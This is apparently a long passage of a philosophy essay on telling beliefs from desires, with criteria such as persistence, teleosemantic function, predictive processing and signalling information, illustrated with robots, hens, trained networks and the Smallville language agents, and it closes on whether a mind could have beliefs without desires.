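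*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) accepts that Smith's version is circular, because the perception in it looks and functions like a belief. It recommends that Humeans save direction of fit by adopting a normative account, like the one the mistake criterion offers. The paper admits that Humeans may not welcome the result. Kantians, who hold that reason alone can move people to act, can accept the normative account too, so direction of fit would no longer give Humeans an argument against them.

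Smith had suggested another way to avoid the problem in a footnote. Frost reports that Smith found talk of direction of fit often too "slack", preferred to speak directly about patterns of dispositions, and wanted the phrase to stand for "whole packages of dispositions". An example from Bromwich shows what the package for a belief might contain. Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are an endangered marine species. Yet when a colleague asks whether she knew this, she shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive anyone. She later says that she didn't realise any marine turtles were becoming extinct, and she has no expectations about what an article on flatbacks will say. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it, because she lacks a whole range of dispositions to act, speak, infer and expect as a believer would. A belief's tendency to vanish on contrary evidence is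 only one disposition in the package.

Packages of roles handle most of the counterexamples. Fred's belief that it won't rain survives the sight of clouds, but it still acts like a belief in other ways: he leaves his umbrella at home, plans a picnic and will be surprised to get wet. Sobel and Copp themselves think that a plausible functionalism would identify beliefs and desires by many roles at once, including their roles in inference. But, as Frost points out, there are then indefinitely many possible packages, and no evident reason why there should be just two directions of fit. A tester also has to decide how much of a package is enough for a state to count as a belief or a desire.

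### A state that vanishes and also prompts action

Smith argued that a state with both directions of fit is "plain incoherent", because the same perception would make it tend both to vanish and to endure. This is a good reason to deny that a state could have both (a) and (b). But Frost points out that nothing in the definition rules out a state with (a) and (c). Such a state would vanish when *p* appeared false, and while it lasted it would move its owner to bring *p* about. Philosophers use the word "besire" for a single state that functions as both a belief and a desire.

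Frost argues that such a state could still lead to action. It would tend to vanish when its owner saw that there was something to do, but an owner with reason to doubt the appearances could keep it long enough to act on it. A badly designed machine could also have such a state. Suppose a delivery robot stores the entry "the parcel is at door 12". The entry makes the robot go to door 12 and put the parcel down, but the software deletes the entry if the camera shows an empty doorstep. If the robot reverses up to the door, with its camera facing away, it delivers the parcel. If it drives up facing forwards, the entry is deleted and the delivery stops. This design is impractical, but it isn't contradictory. Sue may be a human example, because her support for the 49ers sends her to the stadium to cheer them on and disappears when they lose.

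Bromwich defends a different combination, in which a belief responds to evidence against one proposition and motivates action to bring about another. For example, a woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief disposes her to be faithful and to condemn people who are not, rather than to make adultery wrong. The charge of incoherence does not apply because the two propositions are different. Bromwich thinks that all beliefs can motivate in this way, by disposing people to act as if what they believe is true.

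Smith also objects that such states are implausible even if they are coherent. If a moral belief and the motivation to act on it were one state, nobody could have the belief without the motivation. Yet he says depression commonly takes away people's motivation while leaving their values intact. Bromwich replies that Smith asserts this without argument, and cites clinical studies in which depressed people also think irrationally and see themselves and their future in an unduly negative light. The studies show that depression can affect cognition, but not that a depressed man who fails to visit his sick mother has stopped believing he ought to, which is what Bromwich needs to show in such a case.

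Smith's objection suggests a useful addition to the test. If one internal state of a machine seems to play both roles, the tester can try to disrupt one role without affecting the other. In the delivery robot, she could disconnect the motors and see whether the camera still deletes the entry. It would, but this shows only that the entry's effects can be separated, not that there were two entries. To show that there were two, she would have to remove something that ended the motivation but left the record of the parcel's location intact.

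### A robot that shakes hands

The examples so far have mostly treated a state as either going or staying, but it can also give way a little. Take a robot designed to shake hands. It has an expectation of how a handshake will go, and a single setting determines how far it revises the expectation when it meets a real hand. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that it expects the clasped hands to rise by 10 centimetres, and the other person lets them rise by only 4. Its rule for revising is:

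new estimate = old estimate + update weight × (reading − old estimate)

It then pushes in proportion to the gap between its new estimate and the reading.

| Update weight | New estimate | Gap that drives the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

At a weight of 0.9, the robot lets the other person set the movement and barely pushes. At 0.1, it keeps almost all of its original expectation and pushes nine times as hard. By the persistence criterion, the estimate is close to a belief in the first robot and close to a desire in the second, though the robots differ only in this weight. At 0.5, the estimate changes to remove half of the difference, and the robot pushes to close the other half. Smith's charge of incoherence doesn't apply to tendencies that come in degrees, because a state can partly vanish and partly endure, even though it can't wholly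 do both.

The verdict also depends on how long the tester waits. If the other person's hand does not yield at all, the robot with a weight of 0.1 revises its estimate at each new reading, shrinking the gap by a tenth. After 22 readings the gap is about 0.6, the same as for the robot with a weight of 0.9 after one reading. The estimate would never change only if the weight were zero. Anyone who reports that a state "survived" contrary evidence should therefore say how much evidence there was and how far the state moved.

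A thermostat avoids these problems because its reading and its set point are separate numbers. The handshake robot has to use a single estimate as both its reading and its set point, so improving the estimate for one use makes it worse for the other.

### Desires as predictions that resist revision

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that brains work rather like the handshake robot. According to *predictive processing*, a brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and works to reduce the mismatch between prediction and signal. It can revise the prediction, which is perception, or move the body so that the prediction comes true, which is action. The weight the brain gives to a prediction or to incoming evidence is called *precision*. A prediction with high precision resists revision, as the robot's estimate does when the update weight is low.

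Andy Clark, in *Beyond Desire* (2020), argues that this theory can account for desire without adding anything new. On his account, desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions, some of which bring about actions, so a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, apply this account to a hungry rat at a lever. The rat predicts that its hunger will end, and therefore predicts that it will press the lever, and this second prediction causes the press. Defenders of the theory speak of a "desert landscape" with no goals or drives, only predictions.

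The persistence criterion can still separate beliefs from desires here. The rat's prediction that it will not be hungry persists while the rat is hungry and prompts it to eat, so the prediction has (b) and (c) and counts as a desire, whatever the theory calls it. A prediction that is revised when the senses contradict it counts as a belief. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that a "belief" in this field is a probability distribution over a set of states, and that whether it has mind-to-world or world-to-mind fit depends on the decision-making system around it.

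Critics doubt that predictions alone can explain action. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprises could go into a dark room and stay there, correctly predicting darkness. The usual reply is that living things have optimistic predictions that persist despite contrary evidence, such as a prediction of a full stomach. As the agent in the dark room gets hungry, the mismatch between that prediction and its actual state grows, and the agent can only reduce it by going out to eat.

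Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to evidence against it. So a prediction strong enough to work as a desire cannot also be a belief that responds to evidence. One state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. The theory can explain reaching for the mug only if people give less weight to incoming signals about their own movements until the prediction comes true. Yet people can watch their movements as they make them, and correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they think this evidence counts against the view that no level does.

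They also cite people with addictions who feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. The converse case is also a problem for the theory, since a man who confidently predicts that he will drink too much at a party may dread doing so. If confident predictions make themselves true, its defenders have to explain why his prediction does not work as a desire to get drunk.

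*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021), as summarised by Junker and colleagues, raises a problem about learning. A thirsty woman's prediction that she drinks water when she is thirsty can make her drink only if it resists revision. Otherwise a long spell without water would teach her that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty. But the prediction ought to change if she learns that the water is contaminated. A theorist could build the exception into the prediction ("unless the water is contaminated"), but would then need an exception for practically every situation she might meet. If she has separate desires, she can stop wanting that water and keep her other beliefs as they are.

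Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend the theory by pointing to what it can predict. Once an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations are specified, everything else must follow from trying to reduce prediction error over the long term, including how the organism resolves apparent conflicts between belief and desire. They think it is traditional accounts that have too few constraints. Another reply, in *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, is that feeling helps to shift precision from one prediction to another as circumstances change. That would help to explain why the prediction of a full stomach takes over when an animal is hungry. But much of the explanation of motivation then depends on whatever sets the precision, and someone could reasonably suspect that this reintroduces desire. Junker and colleagues raise this suspicion about any account in which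 the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit.

Junker and colleagues think the field already contains two different theories. The older one, in which optimistic predictions resist contrary evidence, does dispense with desires. In the newer one, dating from 2015, an agent compares possible courses of action by how much uncertainty each would remove and how close each would bring it to its "preferred outcomes". It models its surroundings with two tables of probabilities, one for what it will observe in each state and one for how each course of action leads from state to state, and a third table contains its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in a place where everything is blue, with seeing red as a preferred outcome. It explores, sees only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue, but its preference for red does not change. They conclude that it has distinct beliefs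 and desires. The persistence criterion supports the same conclusion, provided that the preference still affects what the agent chooses when it has a choice.

A separate table for preferences is not enough by itself. Sajid and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that learned their preferences by the same rule they used to learn about their surroundings, so they came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. In an environment where they ran into obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a diner who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and eats it for the rest of his life. If the same evidence changes both tables, the agent's preferences and expectations will converge, and the "preference" will not survive contrary evidence as a desire should.

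However, a desire that no evidence could change would keep the thirsty woman drinking water she knew was contaminated. It therefore matters which evidence changes the desire, and the same question comes up again with the value estimates that systems learn from reward. To test the agent that prefers red, one could first show it more blue, and then separately teach it that red things are harmful. Its preference should survive any amount of blue, but it need not survive learning about the harm.

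## Third criterion: what a state was selected to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Biologists say that only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive. A heart that stops pumping is still a heart, but it is failing to perform its function. The function criterion applies this reasoning to mental states, sorting them by what evolution, learning or training selected them to do. Philosophers call the general approach *teleosemantics*.

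This approach could repair a weakness in each of the other two criteria. The mistake criterion needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and a history of selection can supply one even if nobody intended it. The persistence criterion misjudges stubborn beliefs, such as Fred's belief that it will not rain. If what a state was selected to do matters more than how it tends to behave, Fred's state is still a belief, but one that functions badly.

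The philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out much of the theory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she describes a thing's function as, roughly, what things of its type have done that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. They need not do it often. The eyeblink reflex is usually useless, but animals have it because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye.

Millikan argues that a state can have a function even if nobody has been in it before. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because it comes from a mechanism that evolution selected for matching skin to surroundings. In the same way, she thinks, a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards can have a function even if only one person has ever had it.

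### How the criterion separates beliefs from desires

Millikan calls a representation *directive* if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. Desires are directive, even though most may never be satisfied and some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be. She claims only that the mechanisms for making and using desires survived because desires sometimes led to their own fulfilment, which benefited the people who had them. So the farmer who wants rain and can do nothing about it still has a desire, although the persistence test could not determine whether she does.

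A *descriptive* representation is one that helps its user only if the world is a certain way. Suppose a woman believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet. She might use the belief to find the umbrella when it rains, or to work out whether a friend has returned it. The belief can do either job properly, and not by luck, only if there is an umbrella in the closet, and that is what the belief represents.

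*Descriptive* and *directive* correspond to mind-to-world and world-to-mind fit, and other writers call them "indicative" and "imperative". The definitions are not symmetrical, since the directive one mentions a result to produce and the descriptive one mentions a condition that must already hold. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains the difference in terms of a producer that makes a sign and a consumer that uses it. If the sign is descriptive, the producer has to make it match the facts so that the consumer can do its own task. If the sign is directive, the consumer has to make the facts match it.

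Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) defends a related theory that starts from desires. A desire represents the result it exists to produce. A belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires behind them. The woman goes to the closet because she wants an umbrella, and she is guaranteed to get one if there is an umbrella in the closet.

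In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea distinguishes directive from descriptive content by the direction of explanation. As Martínez and Barlassina (2026) summarise his account in *The informational profile of valence*, a directive content explains why something comes about, while the state of the world explains a descriptive content. For example, the fact that the umbrella is in the closet helps explain why the woman believes it is there. If she had wanted it there and put it away, her desire would help explain why it was there.

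### Representations that describe and direct at once

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. Millikan assumes that this is the call's only effect, and that the chicks run without first inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it is directive and means something like "come here and eat". It can serve this function only if there is food, so it is also descriptive and means something like "here's food". Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

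Millikan thinks a pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than either a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. To use a pure description or a pure goal, an animal must be able to combine facts with goals, which requires some capacity for practical inference. She expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later, since organisms often become more complex by splitting a structure with several uses into more specialised ones.

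There is evidence that a honeybee has an inner map of its surroundings, and that another bee's dance makes it mark the location of nectar on that map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts it as pushmi-pullyu too, although it looks like a record of fact and could easily be mistaken for a belief.

The same reasoning applies to simple machines. Suppose a cleaning robot marks dirty patches on its map, and a mark does nothing except send the robot to clean that patch. The mark would then be neither a belief nor a desire. If the robot could also use the mark to estimate how much battery it will need, or to keep away from the patch while someone is asleep nearby, the mark would be more like a belief. What the robot did about the dirt would then depend on something else, such as a goal. So an evaluator who finds that a simple system has states with mind-to-world fit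 should check what else those states do before reporting that it has beliefs and no desires.

Millikan thinks people have pushmi-pullyu representations as well. An intention to go to the dentist on Friday directs a man to go, and it also represents Friday as taken when he plans the rest of his week. It would be wasteful for the brain to store this twice. Unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing and directs another, the intention has the same content in both roles. Smith's charge of incoherence does not apply, because a state can have two functions without having two opposite tendencies.

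Thoughts about social norms may also be of this kind. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" tells a child both what people do and what to do. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral judgments have the function of motivating people, a view that matters for expressivism.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations must be. The worry is understandable, because any useful state has effects that explain why its type survived, and those effects were useful only under certain conditions. One could use the effects to assign the state a directive content and the conditions to assign it a descriptive content. The natural reply is that a belief about an umbrella doesn't lead to any particular action, since what the person does depends on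 what they want. This seems right, but it makes the difference between a belief and a pushmi-pullyu representation depend partly on how many uses the state has, which is a matter of degree.

### A signalling example

Some philosophers have tried to separate descriptive from directive content by measuring information. They start from David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver chooses an act based on it. Franke explains in *Signal meaning* that Lewis gave each message two meanings. Its indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers.

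Martínez and Klein (2016) used a model of this kind in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* to argue that pain is mainly directive. Injury, strain and the threat of injury can all hurt, and the right response to most of them is to protect the part that hurts. A pain therefore carries more information about what to do than about what is wrong.

Martínez and Barlassina state the rule behind this argument, which they credit to Martínez and Klein and to Kevin Zollman:

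- If a state carries more information about the world than about behaviour, it has descriptive content and no directive content.
- If it carries more information about behaviour, it has directive content and no descriptive content.
- If it carries the same amount about both, it has both and is pushmi-pullyu.

Here "the world" means the world as it affects the senses, before the behaviour changes it. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, give this formula for the information that signals *S* carry about states of the world *W*:

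I(S; W) = Σₛ p(s) Σ_w p(w|s) log₂ [p(w|s) / p(w)]

The formula for acts is the same, with acts in place of states. Both results are in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options.

Suppose that the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a yard. The hen has a call for each side, and her call matches the food 90 percent of the time. When she gives the "left" call, the probability of food on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of food on the right falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The information in the call is then

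0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The "right" call gives the same figure, so the average is also 0.53 bits. The amount of information the calls carry about what the chicks will do depends on how often the chicks obey. If they always run to the side she calls, the calls carry 1 bit about their behaviour. If they obey 60 percent of the time and otherwise run to the other side, the calls carry about 0.03 bits.

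| How often the chicks obey | Bits about the food | Bits about the chicks' run | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 1.00 | Directive only |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | Both |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.03 | Descriptive only |
| 0% | 0.53 | 1.00 | Directive only |

The hen and her calls are the same in every row, so only the chicks' behavior changes the classification. That is reasonable up to a point, since a signal's meaning plausibly depends on how its receiver uses it. But the top row conflicts with Millikan's account. She treats a call that chicks simply obey as pushmi-pullyu, whereas the rule classifies it as purely directive, and only because the hen is sometimes wrong. If the hen were never wrong, her calls would carry 1 bit about the food and 1 bit about the chicks' response, and would count as both descriptive and directive. It is odd that a few false alarms should turn a report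 into a pure command, since a false alarm seems to be false precisely because the call means that there is food. Martínez and Barlassina offer the rule as fallible evidence of a state's content, not as a definition, and this case is a good reason to treat it that way.

The bottom row shows that the measure doesn't take into account whether the chicks do what the call is for. Chicks that always run the wrong way are as predictable from the call as chicks that always obey.

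The 60 percent row could describe two very different broods. One might be easily distracted and run almost at random, while the other might weigh the call against other things, such as where it last saw a hawk. Only the second uses the call as information in deciding what to do, but the figure is 0.03 bits for both.

Mutual information also does not distinguish causes from correlations. Calcott and colleagues describe an organism in which a sensor sends a signal that controls a behaviour and, as a by-product, sends an identical signal down a channel that has no effect on the behaviour. Each signal carries 1 bit about the behaviour. A predator watching either one could predict what the organism will do, but only the first makes the organism do it. Calcott and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure of how much control a signal has over an act. Shea's direction of explanation also excludes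 the idle signal, because that signal does not help explain the behaviour. A researcher who can predict a network's action from some internal state has likewise not shown that the state directs the action.

Martínez and Barlassina add a rule of thumb about where a state occurs. States close to sensory input are more likely to be descriptive, and states close to behavioural output are more likely to be directive. They note that very abstract beliefs are also far from the senses, so distance from the senses alone is not enough to show that a state is directive. Someone who applied this rule carelessly to a neural network would classify every state near the output as directive, even one that represents a weather forecast.

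### Commands and triggers

A signal may fully determine an act without being a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that the signalling measures only classify a signal's content, on the assumption that the signal represents something. A heart's contractions reliably move blood around the body, but they do not represent a command for the blood to move. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, the muscle contracts, and Ward sees no reason to say that the neuron represents a command to contract. She calls such states *triggers*.

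On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner can go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, and her intention explains how she would get it in each case. Ward also requires that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This rules out the brain activity that keeps a person balanced while throwing a ball, which contributes to the throw without representing it.

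Ward suggests that this is compatible with the signalling approach if the signal fixes an outcome and leaves the behaviour open. The two may seem to conflict because, in the signalling approach, a fixed response is the mark of a directive signal. If Ward is right, a defender of teleosemantics can say that a directive representation has the function of bringing about the fixed outcome.

It is hard to say what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if those are two behaviours, the heart might qualify as sending commands. Ward suggests that either the purpose of the explanation or the system using the state could settle how finely to count, but acknowledges difficulties with both replies. A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off is a borderline case. If it could also close a window when the boiler failed, the case that it represents 21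 degrees as a goal would be much stronger. This suggests testing a more complicated system by blocking its usual route to an outcome and seeing whether the same internal state leads it to find another.

### Why the criterion suits trained systems

Training gives the parts of a neural network a selection history. It adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that should improve a score, such as prediction loss for a base model, or reward. Structures that helped tend to remain and grow stronger, while later steps tend to alter those that hurt. So part of the reason a network contains a certain structure is often what that structure did earlier in training.

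Training differs from evolution because a network in training does not usually have offspring. Someone who took Millikan's talk of reproduction strictly could deny that training creates functions. But the central idea of her account is that a thing is there because of what earlier things like it did, and that can be true of a structure in a network, as it can of an animal's learned habit. The reply about the chameleon also applies here. A new prompt may produce internal activity that never occurred in training, and this activity can still have a function if it comes from mechanisms that training selected.

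Trained systems are in one way easier to study than animals. Developers can keep the training data and the scoring rule, save copies of the network during training, and rerun the training with something changed, but nobody can rerun the evolution of an animal species.

However, identifying a structure's function requires knowing what it contributed to the score during selection, which is harder to find out than the score itself. Hearts, for example, spread because they helped animals survive, but their function is to pump blood.

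### Where the criterion fails

A history of selection often fits several functions equally well. Suppose developers reward a warehouse robot for fetching boxes, and every box in training is red. An internal state that guided the robot towards boxes also guided it towards red things, and both descriptions explain equally well why the state survived. Showing the robot a blue box would reveal what it does now, but not whether training selected the state for guiding it towards boxes or towards red things.

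The kind of state can be as uncertain as its content. If a state that registered a box on shelf 4 always sent the robot to shelf 4, training rewarded the accurate record and the movement together. The state therefore looks pushmi-pullyu, meaning that it both describes and directs, and we can't tell from its history alone whether it could serve as a record for some other task. Some structures may also have no function and be only by-products of something useful, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood.

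A designer's purpose may differ from what a state was trained to do. If training settles the function, the state behind "butter" in the earlier shopping-list model is belief-like, even though the company meant the list as a diet. The company's purpose still bears on what the printed list is for. Millikan allows for two similar layers in language. A speaker's purpose can add a function to the one a sentence has in the public language, and the two can conflict, as they do when someone lies.

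Designers' purposes can still determine an internal state's function if an engineer chose the part for what it does, as with a thermostat. If developers build a component into a neural network by hand, their reasons for adding it are part of its history.

Under the function criterion, a state with no history of selection is neither a belief nor a desire. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would walk to the fridge and take out the milk just as Davidson would. But under the criterion, he would not believe that there was milk in the fridge or want any, at least at first, because nothing in him would have been selected for what it did. Many people find this absurd. A defender can answer that the theory is about what beliefs and desires are in the creatures that have them, as chemistry is about what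 water is, and that intuitions about freak accidents are weak evidence against it.

Engineers can easily produce milder versions of the case in software by editing a network's numbers directly, or by averaging the numbers of two trained networks to make a third. The parts then have histories, but no training step tested the combination. An exact copy of a trained network doesn't qualify, since copying is a form of reproduction and developers copy networks because of what they do. If the averaged network controlled a warehouse robot, the persistence test could still show whether some state persisted after the network received information that a box was missing, and sent the robot looking for it. But if the robot came back with something red that was not a box, the network's history might not determine whether that was a mistake.

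## Whether there could be beliefs without any desires

Each of the three criteria sorts one state at a time, so none settles whether all of a mind's states could be belief-like. Perhaps nothing can have beliefs unless it also has desires. Stalnaker's definition of belief implies this, because it says that to believe the shop is open is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were open. A woman who has this belief and wants butter will walk to the shop. If she wants to avoid the shopkeeper, the same belief will keep her at home. In both cases, the belief affects what she does only in combination with something she wants.

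Now suppose she has no desires. The definition ranks actions by how well they would satisfy her desires, but now there are none to satisfy. If we say that no action satisfies a desire she doesn't have, then she believes nothing. If we say instead that every action leaves her with no unsatisfied desire, then she believes everything, including both that the shop is open and that it is shut. Neither reading distinguishes someone who thinks the shop is open from someone who thinks it is shut, as any definition of belief must.

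Ruth Barcan Marcus's version, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes beside Stalnaker's, mentions an agent's needs as well as its desires. This leaves slightly more room for beliefs without desires, since a thing can need something without wanting it, as a car needs oil. But a need doesn't dispose a system to act unless some part of the system responds to it, and that part would probably be desire-like.

The underlying difficulty is that a belief alone doesn't dispose anyone to behave in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces this point back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. For example, someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep her dry and doesn't want to get wet.

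### The interpreter's version

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of by attributing them. Daniel Dennett's method, the "intentional stance", is to attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. Her belief that a hurricane may be coming explains this only if she wants to stay safe. If she wanted nothing, the belief would not help anyone predict what she would do.

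Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a being that speaks a completely unfamiliar language. To understand its utterances, the interpreter has to attribute to the being beliefs and desires that make sense of them. If the being wanted nothing, not even to be understood, it is hard to see why the interpreter should treat its noises as assertions.

An interpreter can also easily add a desire where one seems to be missing. Suppose a machine answers every question about the weather correctly. We could say that it has beliefs about the weather and no desires, or that it has the same beliefs and wants to answer truthfully. Both interpretations fit its behaviour. Dennett and Davidson accept that incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. Dennett adds that the intentional stance must explain a system better than treating it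 as a physical object or an artifact does. A barometer fails this test because its mechanism already explains how the needle moves. So if a machine is simple enough to describe without desires, we can probably describe it without beliefs too.

David Lewis's theory makes the dependence explicit. He starts from commonsense platitudes about the mind and replaces the names of mental states with variables. With only two platitudes, the result would be something like this:

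There are states *x* and *y* such that perception typically causes *x*, and *x* and *y* together typically cause action.

Belief is whatever fills the place of *x* in the sentence, and desire is whatever fills the place of *y*. If nothing in a system fills the place of *y*, the sentence is false of that system, so nothing in it counts as a belief either. One could relax the theory to accept a system that fits most of the platitudes, but then one has to decide whether a mind without desires fits enough of them.

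On Humberstone's account, a believer intends not to believe what is false, so every believer has at least one desire-like state, though someone with only this intention would have no aims beyond her own beliefs. Anyone who thinks that evolution or training can set the standard for a belief doesn't need to posit this intention.

### Beliefs defined by what causes them

All the arguments so far except Humberstone's depend on what beliefs do to behaviour. Functionalists can also define a belief by what produces it and by how it interacts with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal roles that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief:

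- Thinking about propositions one believes, from which *p* plainly follows, typically causes the belief that *p*.
- Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red.
- Believing that an action would lead to some outcome, and desiring that outcome, typically causes an intention to act.
- Believing that *p*, in conditions that favour sincerity, typically leads to asserting that *p*.

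Only the role concerning intentions explicitly involves desire, although assertion may depend on a desire to speak. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) similarly divides the conditions on belief into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on a belief's internal role, and desires appear only in the output conditions. A system without desires could still form beliefs from evidence, revise them when the evidence changed, and use them as premises.

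The problem with this reply is that a mind with no desires would lack a central part of the usual role of beliefs, even if it had everything else. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to spell out the roles in detail, put more weight on perception and intention than on inference and assertion. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also report that people commonly take beliefs to form a single category because of their role in producing intentional action.

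Whether a mind could have beliefs without desires depends largely on whether a belief must actually combine with desires or need only be ready to. Representationalists think that believing something typically means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. For Jerry Fodor, the representation must be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Fred Dretske similarly requires that it be poised to guide behaviour. A representation can be ready for a use that never comes, as a street map can be ready for visitors who never arrive. If readiness is enough, a mind with no desires can have beliefs.

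Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks instead that wanting depends on believing. On his account, to want something is to have an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that *p*", which requires some conception of things being the case. He adds that believing arguably does not depend on wanting. This seems plausible for beliefs about the past, for example, which someone could hold and revise without any idea of changing anything.

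### Deleting an agent's goals

*AI Wellbeing* surveys the main theories to find out whether language agents have beliefs and desires, so it treats the two together, but its main example can also be used to separate them. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, where each inhabitant is a program that keeps a file of observations, plans and goals in plain English. A language model turns this file into a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the file that states a fact, and the best candidate for a desire is one beginning "You desire that".

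Suppose someone deletes all the agent's goals but leaves its observations. Suppose also that the language model doesn't supply new goals when it writes the plan, though this would be hard to ensure in practice. The agent still records who lives where and draws general conclusions from its records.

Stalnaker's definition implies that the agent no longer believes any of this, even though no record of the town has changed. This strange result is a good reason to doubt that his definition covers every belief. It is less clear what Fodor's theory implies. The remaining sentences have meanings and cause other sentences, as he requires of beliefs. But he also says that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires only if commonsense generalisations about them come out largely true, and generalisations about people acting to get what they want would no longer apply to this agent.

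Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief by dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences. On his view, something with only some of these dispositions is a borderline believer, and the edited agent could probably be no more than that. *Psychofunctionalists* define belief and desire by their roles in an empirical theory of human cognition. They might deny that the agent had beliefs or desires even before the deletion, because its internal workings are so unlike a person's.

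### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes creatures called the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the ground and take a great interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, as well as beliefs about the weather and desires about how it will turn out. But they can't move, speak or do anything else an observer could detect, and they have no dispositions to do so.

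Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires as well as beliefs, although they are easily mistaken for minds with only beliefs because all they do is watch. Strawson uses them to argue that a desire isn't a disposition to act. If he is right, they show that desire can exist without behaviour, but not that belief can exist without desire. They also weaken the argument from Stalnaker's definition, because they have beliefs without being disposed to act on those beliefs.

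One could object that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, since they would do something about the weather if they had bodies that could move. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) defends Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone organised it into an opera lover. Milligan adds that the conditions can't include a change in what the agent thinks desirable. Without that restriction, Gandhi would count as disposed to mass murder, because he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable.

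More controversially, Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which actions would work. A farmer who wants rain would probably act if she learned how to bring it about, and many people would call that a disposition she already has. Milligan replies that she is disposed only to acquire a disposition. He acknowledges that Smith regards this distinction as a quibble.

His main example is about an ordinary man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. For his friend's sake, the man wants the theory to be true, so he wants the substance to be H2O, though he can't affect what it is. Because he has no interest of his own in the substance, he needn't even feel frustrated or gaze at the night sky.

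Such cases are another reason not to take an AI system's inactivity as evidence that it lacks desires. Even giving the system an opportunity to act, as the persistence test requires, may not be enough to show whether it has any. Roughley describes a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. She could prompt the child, but she says nothing because she wants the apology to be unprompted. A tester who saw only that she could have prompted the child and didn't would wrongly conclude that she had no desire for an apology.

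### What is lost when the desires go too

Roughley extends Strawson's story with his "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. He thinks they could still want things. They would go on setting standards for the weather and noting whether it met them.

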